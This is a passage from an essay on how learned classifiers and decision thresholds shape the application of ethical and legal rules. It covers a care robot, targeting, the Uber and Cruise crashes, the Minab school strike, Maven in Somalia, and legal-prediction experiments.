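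Another of Han and Kim's results is closer to Hart's penumbra. In 36 of their dialogues, the client only hinted at the situation that the exception covers. A client who says "I just don't know what to do any more" may have asked for advice, but on a literal reading of the exception she has not. Individual models followed the literal reading 43% to 92% of the time. The exception had moved the disagreement from "should have asked first" to "has asked for advice", as the regress predicts.

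### When the definition is there

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, provide the best evidence that definitions help. They first tested whether models follow a definition that gives a familiar word an unusual meaning. On 1,244 human-written questions, GPT-6 Astra followed the stated definition 99.8% of the time, while the smaller DeepSeek V4.1 Flash followed it 63% of the time.

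A model can misapply a rule when it does not have the definition of a term in that rule. One contract that Wu and Xiao discuss defines "Trademarks" as the names listed in an exhibit, and another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. Under the definition, the distributor does not have to report use of a confusingly similar name that isn't on the list. A model that saw only the reporting clause got this wrong, and nothing in that clause showed that the word had a special meaning.

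In questions about invented businesses, DeepSeek V4 Flash was wrong 44% of the time about common words with a new meaning, against 15% for words in their usual sense. Its accuracy over all the invented questions rose from 70% to 97% when it was given the definition, but only to 71% when it wrote its own definition from general knowledge. This matters for ethical rules because "harm" and "consent" are common words to which a hospital or a statute may give a special meaning. A care home that adopts a strict definition of consent should therefore give the model that definition with every case, rather than rely on its general knowledge.

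But in real contracts, the source definition fixed only about half the errors. Some of the remaining errors may come from faulty questions, since a model drafted the answer key. When two other models checked 20 of the contract questions, both agreed with the key on only 13. But the definitions also use ordinary words that someone has to apply, and Wu and Xiao note that the deciding fact sometimes lies outside the definition.

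### Agreement where people disagree

If models keep improving, they may soon apply a detailed policy with hardly any inconsistency, but whether that would remove the judgement is disputed. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) offers some grounds for hope. It argues that language models learn what words mean from how people use them in public, and so take part in what Wittgenstein called a form of life. If practice fixes the meaning of a rule in a new case, a model trained on a great deal of practice might be well placed to apply it. Li draws nearly the opposite conclusion from Wittgenstein, arguing that AI can supply missing information but only people can resolve disagreements about what a situation means.

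Li goes too far in holding that AI will always be unreliable at such tasks, because models already match majority opinion in many cases. The hopeful view is harder to defend in the penumbra, where practice has not settled on an answer. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared models with people on 25 legal questions about what is reasonable. The models' answers were often near the human average, but they varied much less than people's and leaned towards governments and companies. On a question about detaining immigrants, a randomly chosen model gave a higher rating than a randomly chosen person 94% of the time.

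A care home that asked several such models about the rigid arm might therefore get the same answer from all of them and mistake a disputed case for a clear one. As Purushothama and colleagues summarise it, *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), by James Grimmelmann, Benjamin Sobel and David Stein, makes a related distinction between whether a model answers consistently and whether its answer measures what ordinary people understand by a text. Better models may answer consistently and still fail to measure that understanding.

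Pruss and Allen's objection would remain even if both gaps closed. They grant for the sake of argument that a model could predict exactly what ordinary people think a legal term covers. Judges would still have to decide whether popular opinion should settle the case, which is a question about values. If a model correctly predicted that 60% of people would call a patient's rigid arm a refusal, the ethics board would know what most people think, but it would still have to choose between a robot that stops too often and one that sometimes washes a patient against her will.

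## How a score becomes a label

In a hybrid system, the choice between those two robots depends on a number. A learned classifier usually outputs a score between 0 and 1, such as 0.25 for "the patient is unwilling", and a threshold turns that score into a label. With a threshold of 0.5, this score produces "consent: yes" and the robot goes on washing, but with a threshold of 0.2 it produces "consent: no" and the robot lets go. *Algorithmic Insurance* (2021), which studies liability for the errors of such systems, calls the threshold "the primary operational decision".

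The function C in D = R(C(x)) therefore has two parts, a trained function s that computes the score and a threshold t that someone picks:

C(x) = "consent: no" if s(x) > t, and "consent: yes" otherwise

Better training can improve s, so that the scores of willing and unwilling patients overlap less. But as long as some scores overlap, the component will make mistakes, and t determines how many of each kind. Lowering t releases more unwilling patients but also leaves more willing ones half washed.

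### Pricing the two errors

Decision theorists choose the threshold t that minimises expected loss. Let p be the probability that the positive label is correct. C_FP is how much worse it is to give a positive label to a case that should be negative (a false positive) than to label it correctly. C_FN is how much worse it is to give a negative label to a case that should be positive (a false negative) than to label it correctly.

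A positive label is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. A negative label is wrong with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. The positive label is cheaper when

(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Only the ratio of the costs matters. If the errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5.

The invented figures for Song and Yeung's design imply such a threshold. If "unwilling" is the positive label, a false positive gives up the 4 gained by washing a willing patient, and a false negative means losing 10 by washing an unwilling one. The threshold is therefore 4/14, or about 0.29, which is why the robot let go at 0.3 and carried on at 0.25.

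Suppose a targeting program labels people as combatants or civilians, and its designers judge that treating a civilian as a combatant is 99 times as bad as the reverse error. The threshold on p, the probability that a person is a combatant, is then 99/(99 + 1) = 0.99. Data on how combatants move or dress can change p but cannot determine the 99, which is a moral judgement about how many combatants an army should spare to avoid killing one civilian.

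(Minimising the average cost is itself a choice. *Algorithmic Insurance* sets thresholds by tail risk, which concerns the rare, very large losses that could ruin an insurer.)

The formula also requires p to be a real probability. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the cases it scores at 0.9 are positive. Many classifiers are not calibrated. *A Machine-learning based Probabilistic Perspective on Dynamic Security Assessment* (2019), a study of predicting whether a power grid will stay secure after a fault, found that cost-based thresholds reduced risk when the scores were calibrated. Risk was high when the scores were uncalibrated, especially if one type of error cost far more than the other.

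The targeting program shows why this is worse when one error is much more harmful than the other. Suppose it gives each person in a group a score of 0.995, but only 90% of them are combatants. The score is above the threshold, so the program labels them all combatants. The expected loss is then 0.1 × 99 = 9.9 per person, compared with 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 if it labeled them civilians.

Checking scores this close to 1 takes a lot of data. *ThinkJev* (2026) tested language models that answered only when their confidence passed a threshold, which the researchers had set on separate data to keep errors under a target. A 1% target requires about 300 independent groups of answers with no mistakes, because a model with a true error rate of 1% would get through 300 by luck about 5% of the time. None of the three Qwen3.5 models met this requirement, so they answered nothing at that target. At a 5% target,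 the largest answered 24.5% of the test decisions and got 3.9% of those wrong. A newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, qualified at every target but made 10.5% errors at the 10% target. An army that wanted to verify a 0.99 threshold would likewise have to establish the true status of hundreds of people its program had labelled combatants.

### When combatants are rare

A test that is usually right can still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose 1% of the 10,000 people in a district are combatants. A program flags 90% of the combatants (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of the civilians (its specificity).

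| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combatants | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Civilians | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,080 people flagged, 990 are civilians, so the chance that a flagged person is a combatant is 90/1,080, or about 8%. The program is still right 90% of the time, but a program that cleared everybody would be right 99% of the time.

For 99% of the people it flags to be combatants, while still catching 90 combatants, the program could flag an average of only 0.9 civilians out of 9,900. Its specificity would have to rise from 90% to about 99.99%.

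The share of combatants in a population, called the base rate, also affects what a score means. Suppose engineers trained the program on equal numbers of combatants and civilians, and it was well calibrated on that data, so that among people who scored 0.99 there were 99 combatants for every civilian. In the district, civilians outnumber combatants 99 to 1. If combatants and civilians there otherwise look as they did in the training data, the two ratios cancel and only half the people who score 0.99 are combatants. The code and the written threshold are the same in training and in the district, so a reviewer would find the error only by asking where the training data came from.

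### Inductive risk

A threshold contains a moral judgement, a point the American philosopher Richard Rudner made about science in 1953, in "The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments". Evidence never proves a hypothesis conclusively, he argued, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical question. People rightly want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner concluded that scientists make ethical judgements as scientists, because accepting hypotheses is part of their job. Philosophers call the chance of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

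*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies the argument to machine learning. In the Fragile Families Challenge, research teams competed to predict how children's lives would turn out, and their low scores suggested that life outcomes are hard to predict. If that conclusion is wrong, people may miss out on more effective policies. If researchers had wrongly concluded that outcomes are easy to predict, governments might have spent money on algorithms that harm the people they are supposed to help. Those interpreting the results had to weigh these risks against each other, even though the competition was not used to make decisions about any child.

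In a 1956 reply to Rudner, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses and leave other people to act on them, rather than accept or reject the hypotheses themselves. One of his reasons was that the same hypothesis can matter to several decisions. A doctor deciding whether to inoculate a child needs to be surer that a batch of polio vaccine is safe than a vet deciding whether to inoculate a monkey, so no single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" suits both.

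Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that anyone who reports a probability of 0.25 has already accepted, on uncertain evidence, the claim that it is 0.25. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of belief is different from accepting a hypothesis about it. That is plausible for a person but less so for a learned component, because engineers have to declare its scores calibrated, based on a finite test, before anyone can use them as probabilities. In the *ThinkJev* experiment, someone also had to decide how large a chance of passing an unreliable model by luck was acceptable. Setting a stricter standard for a targeting program than for a film recommender would be the kind of judgement Rudner described.

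The philosopher of science Heather Douglas argued in 2000 that judgements about the consequences of error enter even earlier, when researchers record their evidence. In a 1978 study, researchers fed rats dioxin and pathologists examined slides of the rats' livers for tumours. Other pathologists later read the same slides and counted differently, and a 1990 review sponsored by the paper industry found fewer cancers. When a slide is borderline, a pathologist can lean towards reporting cancer, which protects the public, or against it, which protects industry from needless regulation. The probabilities scientists later calculate depend on which way the pathologists leaned.

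A score reflects the standard that people used to label the training data. Suppose the nurses who labelled the recordings for the care robot wrote "unwilling" only when a patient cried out or fought. A score of 0.25 then means a 25% chance that these nurses would have written "unwilling". No threshold can separate the silent patients who wanted the washing to stop from those who didn't mind, because the nurses labelled both groups willing.

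I think Douglas's argument holds up against Jeffrey's reply, but Jeffrey's advice is still useful because an expert who reports a probability makes fewer judgements on other people's behalf than one who reports a verdict.

### Giving the rule layer a score

Under Jeffrey's advice, the rule layer would receive the score and hold the thresholds itself, D = R(s(x)). Song and Yeung's system does something like this when it uses utility maximisation. With this design, the woman's son could find the 4 and the 10 in the rule layer and argue that washing her against her will is worse than those numbers imply.

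Passing on the score also lets several rules use it differently. Suppose there is a fire in the home and the robot must decide whether to carry the woman out, although she may object. Leaving a willing woman in the fire might be assigned a loss of 1,000, and carrying out an unwilling one a loss of 10. The threshold for treating her as unwilling is then 1,000/1,010, or about 0.99, compared with 0.29 for washing. The thresholds differ because the stakes do, as with the child and the monkey in Jeffrey's example. If the component applied the washing threshold and passed on only the label, the rule layer would receive "consent: no" at a score of 0.3, and the robot would leave her in the fire.

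Some rules cannot take a score as input. "Do not touch a patient without consent" either applies or doesn't, and the test propositions in Kim and colleagues' system are likewise either true or false. A designer can put a threshold in front of such a rule, which turns the score into a label, though in a part of the system that people can read. Or the designer can replace the ban with a cost, but then a large enough benefit can outweigh the duty. Making the cost infinite does not restore the duty. The threshold becomes C_FP/(C_FP + ∞) = 0, so the robot won't wash any patient who has the slightest chance of being unwilling, which in practice means every patient.

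Scores are also harder to combine than labels. If valid consent requires both willingness and understanding, two labels of "yes" give "yes". If each instead has a score of 0.9, the chance that both hold is 0.81 if they are independent, but without that assumption it could be anything from 0.8 to 0.9. Someone must therefore choose an assumption about how the two are related before the rule layer can combine the scores.

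In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. A company that supplies scores therefore cannot always leave responsibility with whoever applies the threshold.

### Doubt in the law of war

Under Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, a person of doubtful status counts as a civilian. Article 52 has a similar rule for buildings normally used for civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. If there is doubt whether such a building is contributing to military action, attackers must presume that it is not.

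Both articles set legal thresholds without giving a number. Read literally, they would require certainty, a threshold of 1, before someone could be classified as a combatant, which would rule out nearly every attack. States do not read them that way. Britain applies the rule only to "substantial doubt". The Australian and Danish military manuals give people the benefit of the doubt. In Norway's manual, the amount of doubt allowed depends on the importance of the attack and the consequences of not attacking.

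Norway's reading closely resembles the cost formula. If a suspected combatant seems about to launch a rocket, wrongly sparing him becomes much worse. Suppose it becomes 33 times as bad, so that C_FN rises from 1 to 33 while C_FP stays at 99. The threshold then falls from 0.99 to 99/132 = 0.75. It is a separate question whether the law should allow this, since a civilian who happens to look more dangerous gets less protection.

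Schmitt and Schauss (2019), two military lawyers, defend that kind of flexibility in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*. One of their examples is someone digging a hole beside a road who might be planting a bomb. They reject a single level of certainty that every target must reach, and express their approach in formulas whose variables depend on the situation. But they warn against using the formulas to calculate decisions, and leave it to the reasonable commander to judge when there is too much doubt. The designer of a targeting program that compares a score with a threshold can't leave the threshold open, because the program needs a value for it or a function that computes one.

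The United States never joined the Protocol, and from 2015 the Defense Department denied in its Law of War Manual that customary law, which binds states without a treaty, contained any presumption of civilian status. The department argued that a presumption would demand more certainty than war allows and would encourage fighters to hide among civilians. It reversed this position in July 2023, and commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The Pentagon's general counsel, Caroline Krass, described this as a "legal duty to presume" in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*.

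In Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a series published at the US military academy at West Point, lawyers disagreed about the new text. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts objected that it went further than the Protocol, whose rule applies only once there is doubt, and seemed to mean that soldiers should regard their whole surroundings as civilian. They also thought it unsettled whether customary law includes such a presumption. William Boothby, a former legal officer in the Royal Air Force, broadly welcomed the change. He agreed with the manual's position that the law sets no fixed standard of proof and that some doubt does not necessarily rule out an attack. Schmitt called the approach sensible for much the same reason.

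Brian Cox, a former military lawyer, objected that a legal adviser must tell a commander to presume that the target is a civilian, but cannot say how much certainty would overcome the presumption. Under the 2023 text, a person is labeled a civilian when there is no evidence, but the text doesn't specify how much evidence is enough to change the label. It would presumably protect the 1,080 people flagged in the invented district, since an 8% chance hardly "indicates" that someone is a combatant, but it gives no clear answer when the chance is 60%.

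American policy on counter-terrorism strikes has also expressed levels of certainty in words, without numbers. According to Just Security's *“Reasonable Certainty” vs “Near Certainty” in Military Targeting*, the Obama administration required "near certainty" that the intended target was present, and the first Trump administration reportedly lowered this to "reasonable certainty".

The 2023 presumption still appears to be in force. *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026) cites the revised section as current in a legal analysis of a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, and a 2026 Lawfare article quotes the manual's rule that a civilian school is off limits unless information evaluated in good faith indicates a military objective. But the institutions around the rule have weakened. *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026)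 reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's programme for reducing civilian harm, and that US forces have killed hundreds of noncombatants since. Those deaths do not measure how often commanders ignored the presumption, because an attack on a correctly classified target can kill civilians nearby. The article adds that the backlash may bring back part of the programme.

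## Cases and experiments in which the rules held and the classification failed

A self-driving car has run into a woman crossing the road, and an army has bombed a working primary school. The rules against both acts were sound and undisputed, but the woman and the school had been misclassified.

None of the systems involved had an ethical rule layer. The cars followed engineers' rules about motion. In the military cases, people applied the law of war, and software helped them find and sort targets. But as with the care robot, a label was assigned first, and the rule was then applied to that label.

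### A woman pushing a bicycle

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A test operator in the driver's seat was supposed to take over if needed. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, includes a timeline that investigators built from the car's data.

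Uber's software used radar, cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) to detect objects, and labelled each one as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". A label could come with a goal, the direction in which such an object usually travels. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, had the goal of continuing along that lane. The software predicted the object's path from its goal and its tracking history (the places where the sensors had already detected it). If the predicted path crossed the car's own, the car had to change its plan or start avoiding the hazard.

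| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
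| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the software changed the woman's label, it stopped using her old tracking history and predicted her path as if she were a new object. It couldn't infer movement from a single position, so at 5.2, 4.2 and 2.6 seconds it predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough for a little history to build up, the prediction was wrong because of the goal attached to the label. Vehicles and bicycles generally keep to their lane, so the software predicted that she would travel along the lane beside the car, when she was actually walking across it.

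The label kept changing for one woman, whom the sensors tracked until the crash. Dropping the history with each change would make sense if a new label always meant a new object.

The software might have saved her by predicting that she was crossing. It assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could still use their observed speed and direction to predict that they were crossing, as long as it kept detecting them and labelling them as pedestrians. It never gave her that label, which the NTSB attributed to her crossing where there was no crosswalk and to Uber's design making no allowance for jaywalkers.

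The general rule about crossing paths also became useful only at the last moment, too late to stop the car. Uber limited the software's braking to 7 metres per second squared, increasing by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. Under those limits, a car travelling at 44.8 mph (about 20 metres per second) needs roughly 42 metres to stop. The Volvo was 243 feet (74 metres) away at 3.9 seconds before impact and still about 50 metres away at 2.6 seconds. A correct prediction at either moment would have left room to stop, but at 1.5 seconds the distance was under 30 metres.

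The software placed the object in the car's lane 1.2 seconds before impact and treated the situation as an emergency. It then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently, and it relied on the operator to act in the meantime, though no alert told her to. The delay, like a threshold, traded false positives against false negatives. After the delay, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Braking could no longer do so, so with 0.2 seconds left the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently.

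Not every rule in this car was sound. The NTSB found that withholding hard braking when a crash was unavoidable made testing on public roads more dangerous. The rule about crossing paths was sound, but for more than four seconds the labels kept it from applying.

Classification does not fully explain the death. The agency named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked down again 6 seconds before the impact and kept her eyes there for 5 seconds. The agency judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or soften it. It listed Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing cause, and described the system's failure to classify the victim and predict her path as a risk that Uber had not managed. Uber had also switched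 off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking, which can detect pedestrians. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, the warning came 2.5 seconds before impact.

"Bicycle" was an understandable label for a woman pushing one. A person might also have hesitated briefly between "pedestrian" and "bicycle", but would not have considered "vehicle". The harm came because the software used the label to assume where she was going and discarded her tracking history when the label changed. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changes, so that inconsistent classification does less damage. I suspect this kind of repair is often more useful than a somewhat better classifier, because it also helps when no label is quite right.

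### A front impact labelled as a side impact

A driverless taxi in San Francisco misclassified a collision that had already happened. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi struck her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet underneath it, at up to roughly 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

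Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate the collision. The engineering firm Exponent did the technical review, which Cruise published in January 2024. Exponent found that the car's software had detected the collision but misclassified it as a side impact, when the front of the car had hit a pedestrian.

After some types of collision, the software kept the car where it was. After a side impact of the kind it had recorded, it moved the car out of the traffic lane and pulled over, as most people would want after a minor collision with another car. In the notation of the care robot, C returned "side" and R returned "pull over", as R's designers intended for that input.

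To apply the rule correctly, the software had to determine whether someone was under the car. It used the location of the impact as a proxy, much as the block on Grok's images used revealing clothing as a proxy for non-consent, and the rule included no other check. Exponent reported that a camera on the car's left side showed the woman's legs and feet throughout. The software briefly detected the legs during the manoeuvre but never classified or tracked them.

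A car that wrongly stays put after a harmless scrape blocks a lane for a while, but one that wrongly pulls over after running someone down may kill them. If the threshold for moving is based on the ratio of these very unequal harms, a designer should require near certainty that nobody has been run down before the car moves. In November 2023 Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars and changed the software so that a car in the same situation would stay still.

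In this crash, unlike the Uber one, the software did not keep changing its classification. A single wrong label produced the manoeuvre, and there was no operator in the car who might have stopped it. Of all the accidents, this is the clearest example of a seemingly reasonable rule causing harm because its input was wrong. But the software's designers had chosen which collisions should lead to which response, and a rule is arguably flawed if one wrong label can make the car drag a person along the road.

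### A school on a target list

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reports at least 168 deaths, citing UN and Iranian officials. Later totals are somewhat lower. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports 156 civilians killed, 120 of them children.

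The school stood less than 100 yards from an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base and had once been part of it. Amnesty International's study of satellite images, which Livingstone cites, places the building inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. An analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates the new entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016, and Google Earth shows an outdoor play area from 2017.

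The label "military" was probably correct when somebody first applied it. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets, had recorded the building as a military site in its "target coding", according to MEAWW's *US missile hit Iranian elementary school due to outdated intelligence*, which draws on the New York Times. The agency's information then went to Central Command, the headquarters that runs American operations in the region. In D = R(C(x)), x described the building as it had been about ten years earlier, and nobody recomputed the label when the building changed.

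It is fairly clear how a stale label could survive several reviews. For *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) interviewed former military leaders about how a fixed target of this type reaches a strike. Staff select it well in advance from intelligence and satellite images and add it to a list that the military has compiled over decades and that military lawyers scrutinise. Reviewers look at it again in the last day or two before a strike. A reviewer who notices something odd can have software compare old and new images of the site pixel by pixel, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for this in Minab. Without such a comparison, a reviewer looking at a walled compound listed as military in the database had little reason to doubt the label.

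The military experts Albergotti consulted also said that a target identified as a school would have come off the list. If they are right, the rule worked. Even the Pentagon's presumption of civilian status may not have helped, because it no longer applies when the available information indicates a military objective, and an entry in an official database seems to be that kind of information. Someone could therefore follow the presumption exactly while relying on a label ten years out of date.

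That defence weakens if people knew the label was old. Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence, for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The warnings appeared in the platform the Pentagon uses to develop targets. An analyst had also recorded the changes to the site in 2019. The Decoder, summarising the Los Angeles Times, reports that investigators considered the missed note and the lack of a connection between the military's systems the two central failures.

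### What people expected of Maven

The Maven Smart System is software from Palantir that American forces use to plan strikes. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, it combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield, and it can propose which unit should strike a target and with what weapon. Anthropic's language model Claude was part of the system. O'Connor reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, or about one every 86 seconds.

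Early reports mostly cleared the software. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that it was probably an ordinary human mistake in wartime. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a closer look at the images or an internet search could have revealed the school.

The account changed in September, when Bloomberg reported on the Pentagon's internal investigation. Vedomosti's *В США выявили цепочку ошибок, приведших к удару по школе в Иране* (2026), a Russian summary of that report, says the investigation attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, late satellite image updates and excessive trust in AI. iFeng's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of an American media report from 19 September, very likely the same one, adds that commercial satellite images from 2018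 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. It also reports that the analyst's note from 2019 was in a system not linked to the main military intelligence database, and that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag out-of-date or inconsistent information in basic intelligence on potential targets. A Palantir spokesperson responded that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

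The spring and autumn accounts are easier to reconcile than their headlines suggest. People had mislabeled the school years earlier. Others then relied on software to catch such mistakes, but its maker did not consider that the software's job. On this reading, no learned component misclassified the school, and the fault involving AI was that everyone assumed someone else was checking the label.

Minab is therefore weak evidence about learned case classification, and the reports do not establish that an AI mistook a school for a base. It is also no evidence that "civilian" or "school" is hard to apply mechanically. Once somebody looked at the playground and painted walls, there was nothing to interpret and little to weigh. The failure was in detecting the school, or in passing on what an analyst had already detected.

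The case does bear on learned classification in how the rule was used as an answer. According to the Arms Control Association, the White House claimed that all the targets were legitimate military ones. Like the care home's reply to the son, this claim doesn't explain to the parents in Minab why their children's school had counted as a military target.

The US government has said little beyond that. Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial military inquiry had found American forces probably responsible, and a group of Democratic senators asked for the findings in July, according to Stewart and Ali (2026), *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. In late June President Trump said he had not read the Pentagon's report and added "I don't think it was us", according to *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026), an Associated Press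 story carried by 95.5 WSB. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, but the military has not formally accepted responsibility, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg. As of 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings, O'Connor reports.

So much of what is known about the causes comes from anonymous officials, some of whom have an interest in blaming software and some in clearing it. The firmest evidence is the satellite images, which anyone can check. They show that the site had changed years before the strike, but they cannot show who looked at what on the day.

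Since the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven, The Yeshiva World reports. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts determine whether a building is in military or civilian use, which is case classification. Maven may have had no part in labelling the school, but it will help to label such buildings in future. It still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases, so an analyst who learns from Maven that a label is wrong has to get the entry changed by other means. Officials stress that people decide on strikes. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the main risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards, whoever or whatever produced it. That seems right to me for Minab, though this label needed checking ten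 years earlier.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Finding out whether software makes errors more or less common requires comparing many strikes, some with the software and some without. In November 2026 the Intercept and Airwars, a group that documents civilian harm from military action, published an attempt at this for Project Maven, the Pentagon programme from which the targeting software grew. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) compares American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after December 2017, when Maven's image-recognition models reached an air base there. Airwars' own version of the article is *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the counts.

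| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum documented civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, the 153 strikes after December 2017 would have killed about 60 civilians. The additional strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 reflect a higher death rate per strike. A classifier that got worse at telling fighters from civilians would mainly have added to the 19, while a system that found more targets at the same error rate would have added to the 35. Shabibi notes that Maven was meant, among other things, to find more targets faster.

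But other things changed at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed, and the declaration loosened those rules. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes and used private contractors more. Any of these changes could raise the number of strikes and the number of deaths per strike, even without the software. Loosening "near certainty" amounts to lowering a threshold, so the label "target" would cover more doubtful cases even if the underlying scores stayed the same.

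The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and Shabibi accepts that this makes Maven's part in the harm almost impossible to establish. He concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair answer to the people who advertise it as a protection for civilians, but it doesn't show that Maven caused the extra 54 deaths, despite what the headline suggests. A comparison with a country where the rules loosened in the same way without Maven would help, but Maven went into use in Iraq and Syria in the same month as in Somalia.

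The analysis includes one strike, in Syria, for which Maven's role is known. In October 2019, while American special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and tore off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said the three were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm.

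If Barakat's account is true, Maven's only known output, the detection of a vehicle, was correct. The fatal step was classifying that vehicle as a threat, and from what Shabibi reports, the commander did this in the middle of a raid. The case shows how detection by a learned component can put pressure on a human classification, since without Maven nobody would have had to decide in a hurry what the vehicle was. It also shows how misleading an accuracy figure could be, since a system that scored 100% at detecting vehicles would have contributed to these deaths just the same.

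Katrina Manson, who wrote a book on Maven, reports that its first generation of models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in new terrain under uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10%. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because Maven's developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there.

### Experiments with court cases

Accidents and strikes come to public attention because they went badly. They show that a wrong label can defeat a sound rule, but not how often this happens or whether people in the same position would have done better. An experiment that keeps the rules fixed and changes only the source of the labels can come closer to answering these questions.

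Kevin Ashley and Stefanie Brüninghaus built a program called IBP (issue-based prediction) to predict the outcomes of trade-secret lawsuits. It takes the factors in a lawsuit, works out which legal issues they bear on, and predicts the winner by comparing the lawsuit with decided ones. In research published in 2009, IBP predicted over 90% of outcomes correctly when people had read the cases and assigned the factors by hand. Accuracy fell below 70% when a second program, SMILE, assigned the factors instead. SMILE had learned from examples to assign factors to a written description of the facts.

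IBP used the same issues, the same precedents and the same way of comparing them in both runs, so the loss of more than 20 percentage points came from the labels. Accidents don't allow the effects of rules and classification to be separated this cleanly. The experiment also shows why hand-assigned factors make a legal reasoning program look better than it is. The people who assigned them had already done much of the work, and they did it while reading opinions by judges who knew which side had won.

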